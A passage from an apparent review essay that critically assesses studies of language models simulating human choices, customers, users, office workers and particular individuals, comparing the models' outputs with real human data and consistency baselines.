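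Part of that difference may come from the formula, which makes it harder to score well on a dataset in which people are closely divided. Suppose a prediction is off by 0.1. If an even spread would be off by 0.4, the prediction scores 75. If people are more evenly divided and an even spread would be off by only 0.15, the same error scores 33. Comparing the raw distances for surveys and for choices would show how much of the gap remains.

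How much people disagree also affects whether instruction tuning helps. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and eventually tuning lowered the score. With two possible answers, this happened once the split was more even than about three to one. The researchers think this happens because instruction tuning rewards a model for finding one good answer, while a base model learns to reproduce the variety of its training text. However, they also measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the base models' answers from next-word probabilities but asking the tuned models to state percentages.

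Stating percentages is a different task from choosing. A model could correctly report that 45% of people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and still cooperate nine times out of ten when it plays. A high SimBench score shows that a model can predict how a group would divide. That would be enough for a forecast, but a simulated market with a thousand players needs the players' own choices to divide that way.

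### Training a model on human choices

The models described so far learned mainly to write text and to be helpful. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur to choose as people do. They collected more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each participant's session in words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these sessions to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text.

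Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. They scored it by the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit them to each individual.

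*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) makes the most important criticism for anyone who wants to simulate people, which is that Centaur's scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given all of the person's earlier choices. If someone picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying and then picks the right-hand one 50 times, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a model that played by this rule on its own would never switch machines.

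Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task like the one above, where the better machine changes halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama had been worse at prediction, but its adaptation was closer to what was expected. That expectation came from a simple learning model rather than human data, though people are known to switch after a few trials. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur stuck with an old rule and strayed from the right one far more often than people did.

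Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, with better results. Both groups used the horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur as it affects people, and that its choices didn't improve in the same way over the six trials. These results may contradict each other less than they seem to, because two players can earn similar totals while choosing differently. But they do mean that Centaur's success at prediction doesn't prove it would behave like a participant.

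Another criticism, from *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025), is that Centaur seems to rely on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task. Liu and Ding replaced the task instructions in four experiments with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people better than the specialised models did. But the rest of the text showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor should not have expected them to answer "J" every time. Centaur also predicted less well without the true instructions, so it had been using them.

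Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut idea more thoroughly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), using 14 smaller models they had trained on the same data. In 27 experiments, they kept each person's choices but blanked out what the person had seen and the outcomes. The models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone were not enough, at least for these models.

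Oh and Gobet also found that, on experiments of a kind covered in training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could do as well as their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model without that training. Training on human choices seems to teach a model much more about familiar experiments than about people in general. Other tests of Centaur support this. In the shekel game, its requests were varied but unlike people's. On SimBench, it scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama, although it was better at preserving the variety of answers where people disagreed.

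Many psychologists object instead that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring" in this context. Marcel Binz, who led the project, agreed that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. Even that would be a considerable achievement if the question is whether a model behaves like people, but Centaur does not yet do so reliably when it plays alone.

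### The same person in different tasks

A simulated group can match people in every game and still be wrong about the individuals. Suppose the same half of people take a risky bet in each of two games. A model that chooses at random in each game matches the share of people who take the bet, so D is 0 for each game. But half of its simulated players take the bet in only one game, which none of the people do, so D is 0.5 for the two games together.

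Centaur couldn't learn such patterns, because its data did not link one person's results across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur* (October 2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues collected linked data from about 600 people, who each did up to six of 12 tasks. The tasks involved learning from rewards, weighing risks or delays, working out categories and dealing with other people. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on Centaur's data, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's record in another.

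To check that the model used each person's record, the researchers replaced it with someone else's. The model gave the correct choice more probability with the person's own record than with the replacement: about 7% more in tasks about risk and delay, about 6% more in social tasks, 2% more in learning tasks and under 1% more in tasks about categories. These are relative increases, so 7% would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.535. The effects are small, but they vary across tasks as expected, since a taste for risk is more likely to carry over from one task to another than skill at sorting shapes.

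On tasks that the researchers had left out of the new training, Cross-Centaur beat their version of Centaur in nine of 12 cases, usually by less than 1%. It also remained less varied than people. When it predicted how many points each participant would lose by choosing the worse of two slot machines, it got the general level right but predicted too few very good and very bad players.

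## Simulated customers and users compared with real ones

In most of the games and surveys, people's choices cost them little or nothing. Companies also want to know what people will do with their own money, and some test or train sales agents on language models that play the customer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real ones whose payments were on record. The simulated customers showed too much interest, mainly when they played people who never bought. Telling them they could be uninterested corrected the average but made them too reluctant when they played buyers. Part of this error may arise because real customers have information that the models can't access.

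### Talking like a customer and deciding like one

Chen separates two ways in which a simulator can match people. Communicative fidelity is how closely it matches the way customers talk, including their style, message length, politeness and type of utterance, such as a question or a refusal. Decision fidelity is how closely it matches the way they move towards or away from a purchase. Earlier checks mostly compared simulators with paid participants who were assigned a goal, such as booking a flight. These participants could get annoyed, but they never had to decide whether they wanted the flight, so such comparisons can't test decision fidelity.

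At any point in a sales conversation, a customer is in a decision state, such as resisting the offer or considering it. A simulator has decision fidelity if its simulated customers, given the same conversation so far, move to each possible next state with the same probabilities as real customers. A stricter version, which Chen treats as the one that matters, requires these probabilities to match separately for eventual buyers and eventual non-buyers.

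The stricter version detects errors that cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose 100 customers will eventually buy and 100 won't, and 10 of the buyers and 50 of the non-buyers resist in their next message. A simulator playing the same customers resists 30 times in each group. Both overall rates are 60 out of 200, but the simulator resists 20 times too often as a buyer and 20 times too rarely as a non-buyer.

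### Parents on a matchmaking service

The data come from a Chinese matchmaking service, where a language model sold memberships to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen ended these transcripts at the payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

The main test used 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers. Chen stopped each one 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages, and each time had Claude write the parent's next message. Claude saw the real conversation up to that point and a profile of the family, including education, job, income and the child's age. Chen told it to write briefly and casually, as people do in a chat.

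Another prompted model then assigned a state to both the real message and the simulated one. The states form a scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The error is the simulated score minus the real one, so a positive error means that the simulated parent was too close to buying. This table gives the average errors, including those of a second simulator that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version of Claude with an extra instruction:

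| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.428 | +0.098 | 0.330 |
| Claude, told it may be uninterested | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

Among parents who did not buy, those simulated by Claude resisted less often than real ones (13.5% of messages against 25.1%) and considered the offer more often (40.1% against 21.9%). In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share about to buy was 4.3% in both groups, so Claude did not exaggerate how often non-buyers came close to buying.

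The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated parents would teach it to pitch more than it should to real parents.

No person checked the labels. When Chen had DeepSeek label 150 of the conversations, the difference between non-buyers and buyers was slightly larger, so the result doesn't depend on one model's labels. Despite its title, the study doesn't measure walking away, because every comparison uses a message that a parent sent. Parents who stopped replying count only through their earlier messages. Ivey and colleagues' finding that simulated users rarely end a conversation is better evidence on that point.

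### Style, instructions and training

Chen did not score the simulators' style, so the study can't show whether the ones that wrote most like parents also decided most like them. The closest evidence comes from the version of Claude with the extra instruction, which told it that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or evasive and gave examples of curt replies, such as "mm" and "busy".

The instruction reduced Claude's average error from +0.24 to −0.04 and nearly eliminated the shortage of resistance among non-buyers. But Claude also became too reluctant in the buyers' places, and the difference between the two groups hardly changed. Anyone who checked only the averages would have thought the problem solved. (With 200 conversations, the margin of error on the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.51, so the instruction may have helped more than it seems.)

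Real examples had a similarly limited effect in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026). The study used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the next message instead, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Huang concludes that showing a model real users' replies teaches it how users talk but not when they push back. The examples brought GPT-6 Luna's overall rate closer to that of real users, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements.

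Some newer models do better at this. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements, compared with 21% and 9% for people. It responded to the chatbot's stance at least as strongly as people did, but pushed back far more often overall. GPT-6 Luna's overall rate of pushback was more realistic than Claude's, but its reactions to the chatbot's stance were less so.

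Chen suggests training simulators on the conversations of real non-buyers but did not try it. *MIMESIS* (2026) shows that training can improve how simulated users converse. It reports that a trained model with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 on a test of conversational fidelity, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. According to Chen, that test covers how users communicate, not what they decide.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, trained a simulator on shoppers' decisions in recorded sessions from a large Asian shopping platform. They then checked it against a real experiment in which the platform had compared two ways of ranking products and found a change in how often shoppers clicked on products. The trained simulator, with only 2 billion parameters, reproduced 71% of that change, while the same model without training reproduced almost none. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which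 had no such training, overstated the change by factors of about 1.6 and 2.2. This is a single experiment, and the simulators might rank differently in another. Of the four simulators that people judged, the trained one produced the sessions that were hardest to tell from real ones. Looking human and predicting behaviour went together here, but the sessions consisted of clicks and scrolling, with little writing style to copy.

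### What the customer knows and the simulator doesn't

A parent who writes "Busy" may have reasons that don't appear in the conversation, such as having no money to spare, having joined another service, or knowing that the child has met someone. The simulator has only a short profile and the conversation so far. Chen attributes the difference between simulated and real parents to instruction tuning, which rewards a model for being helpful and engaged, and considers missing information an unlikely cause because the simulator sees the same conversation as the parent. That argument leaves out what the parent knows from outside the conversation.

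Even a perfect simulator could fail the stricter definition. In the example with 200 customers, suppose the conversations of buyers and non-buyers look exactly alike so far. A simulator can then do no better than resist 30% of the time in both groups. That rate is correct given the information available, but wrong for buyers and non-buyers separately. Only a simulator that could tell from the conversation who was going to buy would pass.

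This objection applies especially to Chen's main measure, the difference between the two groups' errors. Subtracting one error from the other removes any excess interest that the simulator shows towards everyone, which is the part most likely to come from its training, and leaves the part that missing information could produce. The version of Claude with the extra instruction fits this explanation well, because it was nearly right on average but a little too keen as a non-buyer and a little too reluctant as a buyer.

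The difference grew from 0.05 at the first stopping point to 0.15 at the second and 0.71 at the third. Chen attributes the growth to real non-buyers' fading interest, which the simulator can't reproduce. But messages sent just before the decision are also more closely related to the outcome than early ones, so a simulator that didn't know the outcome would do worst there anyway.

Missing information can't explain all of the error, though. A simulator that lacked only information about who would buy should still match the average rate of resistance. Real parents resisted in about 20% of messages overall, but the parents simulated by Claude without the extra instruction resisted in about 13.5%, among both buyers and non-buyers. If they had resisted in 20% of messages in both groups, the rate among non-buyers would have been about 5 points too low. It was 11.6 points too low, so more than half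 of that gap comes from too little resistance in general.

Claude's average error for buyers is also small partly because larger errors cancel out. Its simulated buyers were keener than real ones by 0.20 and 0.28 at the first two points, and less keen by 0.20 at the third.

Researchers could separate the two causes by telling the simulator the customer's actual reasons, or just the outcome, and checking whether it still asked about the price. They could also have people continue the same conversations from the same profiles. If people made the same errors, the profiles would be the cause.

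Some companies already give simulators more information. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated shoppers at Shopify, which runs online stores. Each shopper gets a product to look for and traits such as price sensitivity, based on a store's past visitors. When stores changed their design, the simulation correctly predicted 77% of the time whether shoppers would add products to their carts more or less often. That is useful if it holds up outside the company, but the figure alone doesn't show how much the extra information contributed.

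A simulator can also draw on knowledge that the real user lacks. Huang had another model judge whether the chatbot's position was correct. When the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken opinion, GPT-6 Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one case, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, the chatbot agreed, and the simulated user then explained why the argument was wrong. In a follow-up test, instructing the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced such objections from 57% to 41%.

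### First clicks on a web page

The missing-information objection is weaker when people and models start with nearly the same information. In a first-click test, designers show people a picture of a web page or app, give them a task, such as activating a membership, and record where they click first. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) repeated 12 such studies with language models. The original studies came from organisations testing their own designs and included 3,431 people and 45 tasks. The model received the same picture and task, plus a list of the elements it could click, because it was bad at giving exact positions.

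In the main version, GPT-4.1 read a description of the whole group of participants and estimated how many would click on each element. In 71% of tasks, it correctly predicted which element people would click most. But its distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks, and failing to find a difference in the others doesn't prove that they matched. GPT-4.1 predicted clicks on an average of 5.4 different elements per task, compared with nine for people, and usually assigned most of the clicks to one element. It often chose an element whose label resembled the wording of the task, and it missed people's misunderstandings of other labels. Designers run such tests largely to find these misunderstandings, so predicting the most popular element is not enough.

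Kuric and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

- GPT-5.2, a newer model, spread its clicks over 6.5 elements. The share of tasks with a significant difference fell to 44%, a change that could be due to chance. Letting it reason before answering made no significant difference to its clicks.
- Lowering the temperature, or restricting the model to likelier words in another way, had no significant effect on the clicks.
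- Replacing the description of the real participants with a generic one had no significant effect either.
- Having GPT-4.1 play the participants one at a time, each with their own profile, made the results much worse. The simulated people nearly all clicked on the same element, and their clicks differed significantly from real ones in 96% of tasks.

The last result suggests that predicting how a group will divide is different from simulating its members' choices, a distinction SimBench did not test. GPT-4.1 could predict the split to some extent, but the choices of its simulated individuals did not split that way.

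All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform runs first-click tests with people, so they have an interest in the result. They expect later models to have the same faults, but GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and they did not try training a model on real clicks.

### Days at the office

A single click can't show whether a simulator keeps up realistic behaviour for hours. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (September 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office with 11 cameras for a working week. They sorted what people did into six activities: using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone and being out of the room. Of the 55 people filmed, they analysed the five who were there most, typically for about four days each.

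The researchers then simulated the five people for eight-hour days in a text model of the office, using Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested six versions, each with different information about the person. One had only a name and pronouns. Three others added a self-description, a summary of the person's recorded habits or two full days of real activity. The last two used statistics from the recordings, such as how often the person went from computer work to a conversation. In one of these, the statistics alone determined the next activity, and the language model only filled in the details.

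Cheng and colleagues scored how each simulated person divided the day among the activities, using a measure that is 0 for a perfect match. They also counted changes of activity, and measured how much a person's days differed from one another:

| Simulation | Error in time shares | Changes of activity per day | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 27 | 0.097 |
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | 14 | 0.058 |
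| Descriptions or example days | 0.19 to 0.24 | 12 to 16 | 0.043 to 0.064 |
| Statistics from the recordings | 0.01 | 59 to 65 | 0.018 to 0.026 |

The simulated people stayed with each activity too long when the model had only a name, and giving it a self-description hardly helped. When the model was given the statistics, they spent the right amount of time on each activity but changed activity more than twice as often as real people, and their days were more alike than in the other conditions. A manager who looked only at the time shares would miss both faults. All three language models showed the same pattern, though the size of their errors differed.

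Averaging over the five people also made the simulations look more accurate than they were for each person, because some individual errors cancelled out.

The statistics came from the same days that the researchers used for scoring, which made a close match easier. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-mini, they left out one day at a time and predicted it from the rest. The error in time shares rose to between 0.071 and 0.075 with the statistics, still far below the 0.28 to 0.30 without them. But averaging the person's other days gave an error of 0.065, so for this purpose the simulation added nothing to the records it was built from.

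## Imitating a particular person

Averaging over the five office workers hid errors about each of them. When a model imitates one named person, averaging can't hide its errors. That person's friends, who know what the person thinks of big cities and which jokes the person makes, can also notice mistakes that strangers would miss. People who read a model's imitations of Reddit users' replies had seen only some of each user's history, so they could check much less than a friend could.

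### Strangers and friends as judges

For *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer donated about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all. The researchers used them to build five imitations of the volunteer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They relied on three techniques:

- Fine-tuning on the messages teaches the model the volunteer's habits of writing.
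- Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. Before each reply, a program finds the five past exchanges closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt.
- A memory system also looks up past exchanges, but first organises them into linked notes.

One imitation used only fine-tuning, one only retrieval and one only memory. The other two combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or memory.

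The test had 60 questions, half about daily life ("What news did you see recently?") and half about opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions in the news. For each question, judges saw the volunteer's real answer and the five imitations in random order, and ranked all six by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Another five were strangers who received a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

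The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and they ranked the imitation with memory but no fine-tuning significantly above the real answer. The friends found the imitations without fine-tuning the least convincing, so a developer who tested only with strangers could have chosen one of the worst imitations.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or smaller ones. The real answer began, "Big cities. You get to meet all kinds of people". The strangers' favourite imitation also leaned towards big cities, but included a line about sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger has no reason to doubt that line, but a friend might know that the volunteer never says such things.

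Fine-tuning helped most with daily conversation, where brevity and informal wording matter. Retrieval and memory helped more with opinions, and combinations of these methods did best overall. Judges ranked retrieval plus fine-tuning above retrieval alone 69% of the time and above fine-tuning alone 61% of the time.

A model that looks up a person's old messages can still get their opinions wrong. When asked about films, two versions that drew on the same person's messages gave different answers. The one with retrieval alone said it mostly liked action and fantasy, while the one that was also fine-tuned said mostly science fiction. Tastes can also change over ten years, which may be why the best imitation's wording stopped getting closer to the volunteer's once it had about eight years of messages.

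The study had only one volunteer and 12 judges, and its significance tests treat every ranking as independent, although each judge made many. The strangers judged which answer fitted the profile, not which came from a human, so their choices don't show that the model would pass an ordinary Turing test.

A much larger study of public figures supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo answered questions as panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. For each panellist, the model received only the opening paragraph of their Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults, who didn't know that a model had written any of the answers, rated the model's answers as more authentic than the panellists' own. Most viewers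 know panellists only by their public image, and a model may match that image better than a real politician who hesitates or digresses, much as GPT-4.5 may have matched judges' idea of a human.

Friends are not perfect judges either. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute chats with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person, with 12 people imitated in all. Judges accepted the real person as genuine only 71% of the time, and the best imitation, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a memory system, 44% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, was accepted 25% of the time. It had the same memory system and a sample of the person's messages, but no fine-tuning. GPT-4o was accepted 5% of the time. The models without fine-tuning were too polished and enthusiastic.

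Judges who often texted the person were better at spotting imitations. Close friends and even siblings had trouble if they seldom texted the person. Knowing someone well evidently helps less in a short chat than knowing how they type. Judges also did well when they asked about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. Those questions exposed the model's lack of access to the news and the person's location, so they are a weak test of how well it could imitate the person.

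### Competing with a friend's imitation

In November 2026, *Who are you?* introduced the Personal Imitation Game, which compares a model's imitation of a particular person with a friend's. Three people who know each other share a chat room for up to ten minutes and discuss a problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. One is the judge, one is the target and behaves normally, and the third pretends to be the target. The judge knows who is being imitated and has to say which player is really that person. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the judge gave the target for a birthday.

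Ten groups of three friends first played 30 rounds in total without any AI. Judges picked the right person in 17 of them, or 57%, which is not significantly better than guessing. A model's success is therefore hard to interpret, because it could do well simply because the game gives judges too little information. The ban on personal questions removes much of friends' advantage over strangers, whereas Guo and colleagues' questions about opinions let friends use what they know about each other.

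The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, imitate the study's lead author. He supplied an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over ten years on six platforms, along with a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The researchers did not fine-tune the model. Before each reply, a program searched the archive for the 50 most relevant extracts. The judges were 20 of his friends, who didn't know an AI was involved.

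In ten rounds, the model and a friend of the author each pretended to be him, and judges picked the model as the real author in seven. In another 20 rounds, the model played against the author himself, and judges picked the model in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. With so few rounds, a significant difference would have required the model to win nine of the ten rounds against friends, or the author to win 15 of the 20 against the model. The model's true win rate against the author could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

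The rounds against the author may also have favoured the model. He was answering two chats at once, and his friends had already read the model's imitation of him in an earlier round.

Friends recognized the model mostly because it overdid the author's style. They noticed too many emojis and three messages that began "Yo bruh" in the same format. The model had learned his expressions but not when he uses them. One friend pointed out that he often says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, while the model said it far too early.

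Other clues came from the model's behaviour rather than its style. When one friend called the model incompetent, it didn't respond, and the friend said the author would have pushed back. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, the model didn't take up the reference. It also tended to summarise everything at once and avoid direct questions. The instruction to stay on topic may have caused some of this, but the model also repeated its messages despite being instructed not to. Even so, only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

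### Wording, opinions and reasoning

A model can imitate a person's wording well and their opinions badly, or the reverse. Someone who wants it to draft emails may care most about the wording, while someone who wants to predict the person's vote needs the opinions.

Even for wording, an imitation's success depends on who checks it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested models against software that checks whether texts have the same author. Models given only a prompt did not evade detection. The paper also describes a man who murdered his wife and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He fooled some of them for a time, but a linguist detected the imitation through detailed analysis. A friend's verdict is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has matched someone's wording.

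Reasoning is harder to test, because a model can find an old opinion in someone's messages but has to work out what the person would say about something new. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested reasoning by having models imitate AI researchers. They collected the papers of 217 scholars and used 100 of them in the main experiments. They gave a model a research problem from a scholar's latest topic, along with extracts from two of the scholar's papers on earlier topics, and asked it to propose a solution. Since the topics differed, the model couldn't do well just by reusing the old methods.

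GPT-5-nano scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for its similarity to what the scholar had done. It also scored five aspects of the scholar's way of thinking, including how they frame problems, what trade-offs they prefer and which approaches they avoid. The table compares proposals written with no papers, with a random scholar's papers and with the right scholar's papers. The last three columns show the average score across the five aspects.

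| Model | Similarity: none | Random | Right | Thinking: none | Random | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 |

Giving models the right scholar's papers instead of a random scholar's raised similarity by 0.13 to 0.19 points and scores for individual aspects of thinking by 0.07 to 0.28. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can imitate a scholar's observable behaviour. But compared with giving no papers, the right papers slightly lowered similarity for all four models and raised the average thinking score by at most 0.05. Most of the gain over a random scholar's papers therefore comes from irrelevant papers lowering the scores, rather than from anything the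 models learned about the right scholar.

The scores also seem to reflect the general quality of a proposal. GPT-5.1 scored 4.10 for thinking like a scholar when it was given someone else's papers, far higher than Llama scored when it was given that scholar's own papers.

Three PhD students then sorted proposals by GPT-5.1 and the larger Qwen3-235B, 100 for each model and type of input, into four categories: unrelated to the scholar's thinking, simple imitation of past work, a failed attempt at the scholar's way of thinking, and a successful one. When the models received papers on earlier topics, 51% of GPT-5.1's proposals were simple imitation, 38% were failed attempts and 2% were successful. For Qwen, the figures were 58%, 31% and 0%. Simple imitation and failed attempts together made up 89% for each model. When the models received the scholar's other papers on the same new topic, that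 share rose to 93% and 95%, but successes were still no more than 4%.

The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Whether a proposal merely copies old methods or tries and fails to think like someone is a matter of interpretation, so the combined 89% is more reliable than the split between the two categories.

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can't yet apply a scholar's way of thinking to new problems. The ratings fit that conclusion, but the students rated only the models' proposals. If they had also rated the scholars' real solutions without knowing who wrote them, some of those might have failed too, because scholars change their approach when they change topics. Co-authors and reviewers also shape published papers, so the papers are an imperfect record of how one person thinks.

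Training widened the gap between wording and reasoning. When the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3 8B on all the scholars' papers, with a profile to identify each scholar, its proposals shared more words with the real solutions, but its average score for thinking fell from 3.56 to 2.87.

### How consistent people are with themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect imitation would sometimes differ from the answer on record. None of the three 2026 studies of friends, game players and scholars measured how often people's answers change. Guo and colleagues compared the imitations with the volunteer's single answer to each question. They could have asked the same questions again a month later and added the new answers to the ranking. If friends had also often ranked an imitation above the volunteer's second answer, ranking below the first would be weaker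 evidence that an imitation was poor.

The 71% that Shi and colleagues report for real people and the author's 13 wins out of 20 are useful human baselines, but they measure how recognisable someone is. A perfectly consistent person can still be hard to recognise in a three-minute chat.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and had them complete surveys and economic games. On questions from the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. In results updated in November 2026, a model given only a person's demographics matched 60.4% of their answers. Given the person's interview and their answers to other surveys, it matched 72.8%. A model fine-tuned on other participants' data matched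 75.2%.

These simulations came close to people's own consistency, but 79.5% is not a strict upper limit. Suppose someone answers each question independently every time and gives answer *i* with probability pᵢ. The chance of matching their own earlier answer is

p₁² + p₂² + …

while a model that always gives their most common answer is right with a probability equal to the largest p. For someone who says yes 80% of the time and no 20%, the first figure is 68% and the second is 80%. The model would predict this person better than they "predict" themselves, but it would be a worse copy because it never wavers. A score equal to the person's own consistency is what a perfect copy would get, and a higher one can be a sign that the model is too predictable.

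A score just below that level can also be misleading, as Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, found. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), names the model as GPT-4.1 and gives the same participants' consistency on an earlier set of questions:

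| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The same people asked again | 0.817 | – |

Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 gives the model a score of 92%, but random answers would get 77% by the same calculation. The model was nearly as accurate when it knew nothing about the person, because many people give similar answers. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who answer higher than others also have higher predicted answers. The 500 answers raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still weak. Asano and colleagues similarly found that a person's own record only slightly improved predictions of their choices in other tasks.

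Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved their predictions of people's opinions and personality, but not of their choices in economic games for real money. In those games, the simulated people remained more rational than the people they were supposed to imitate.
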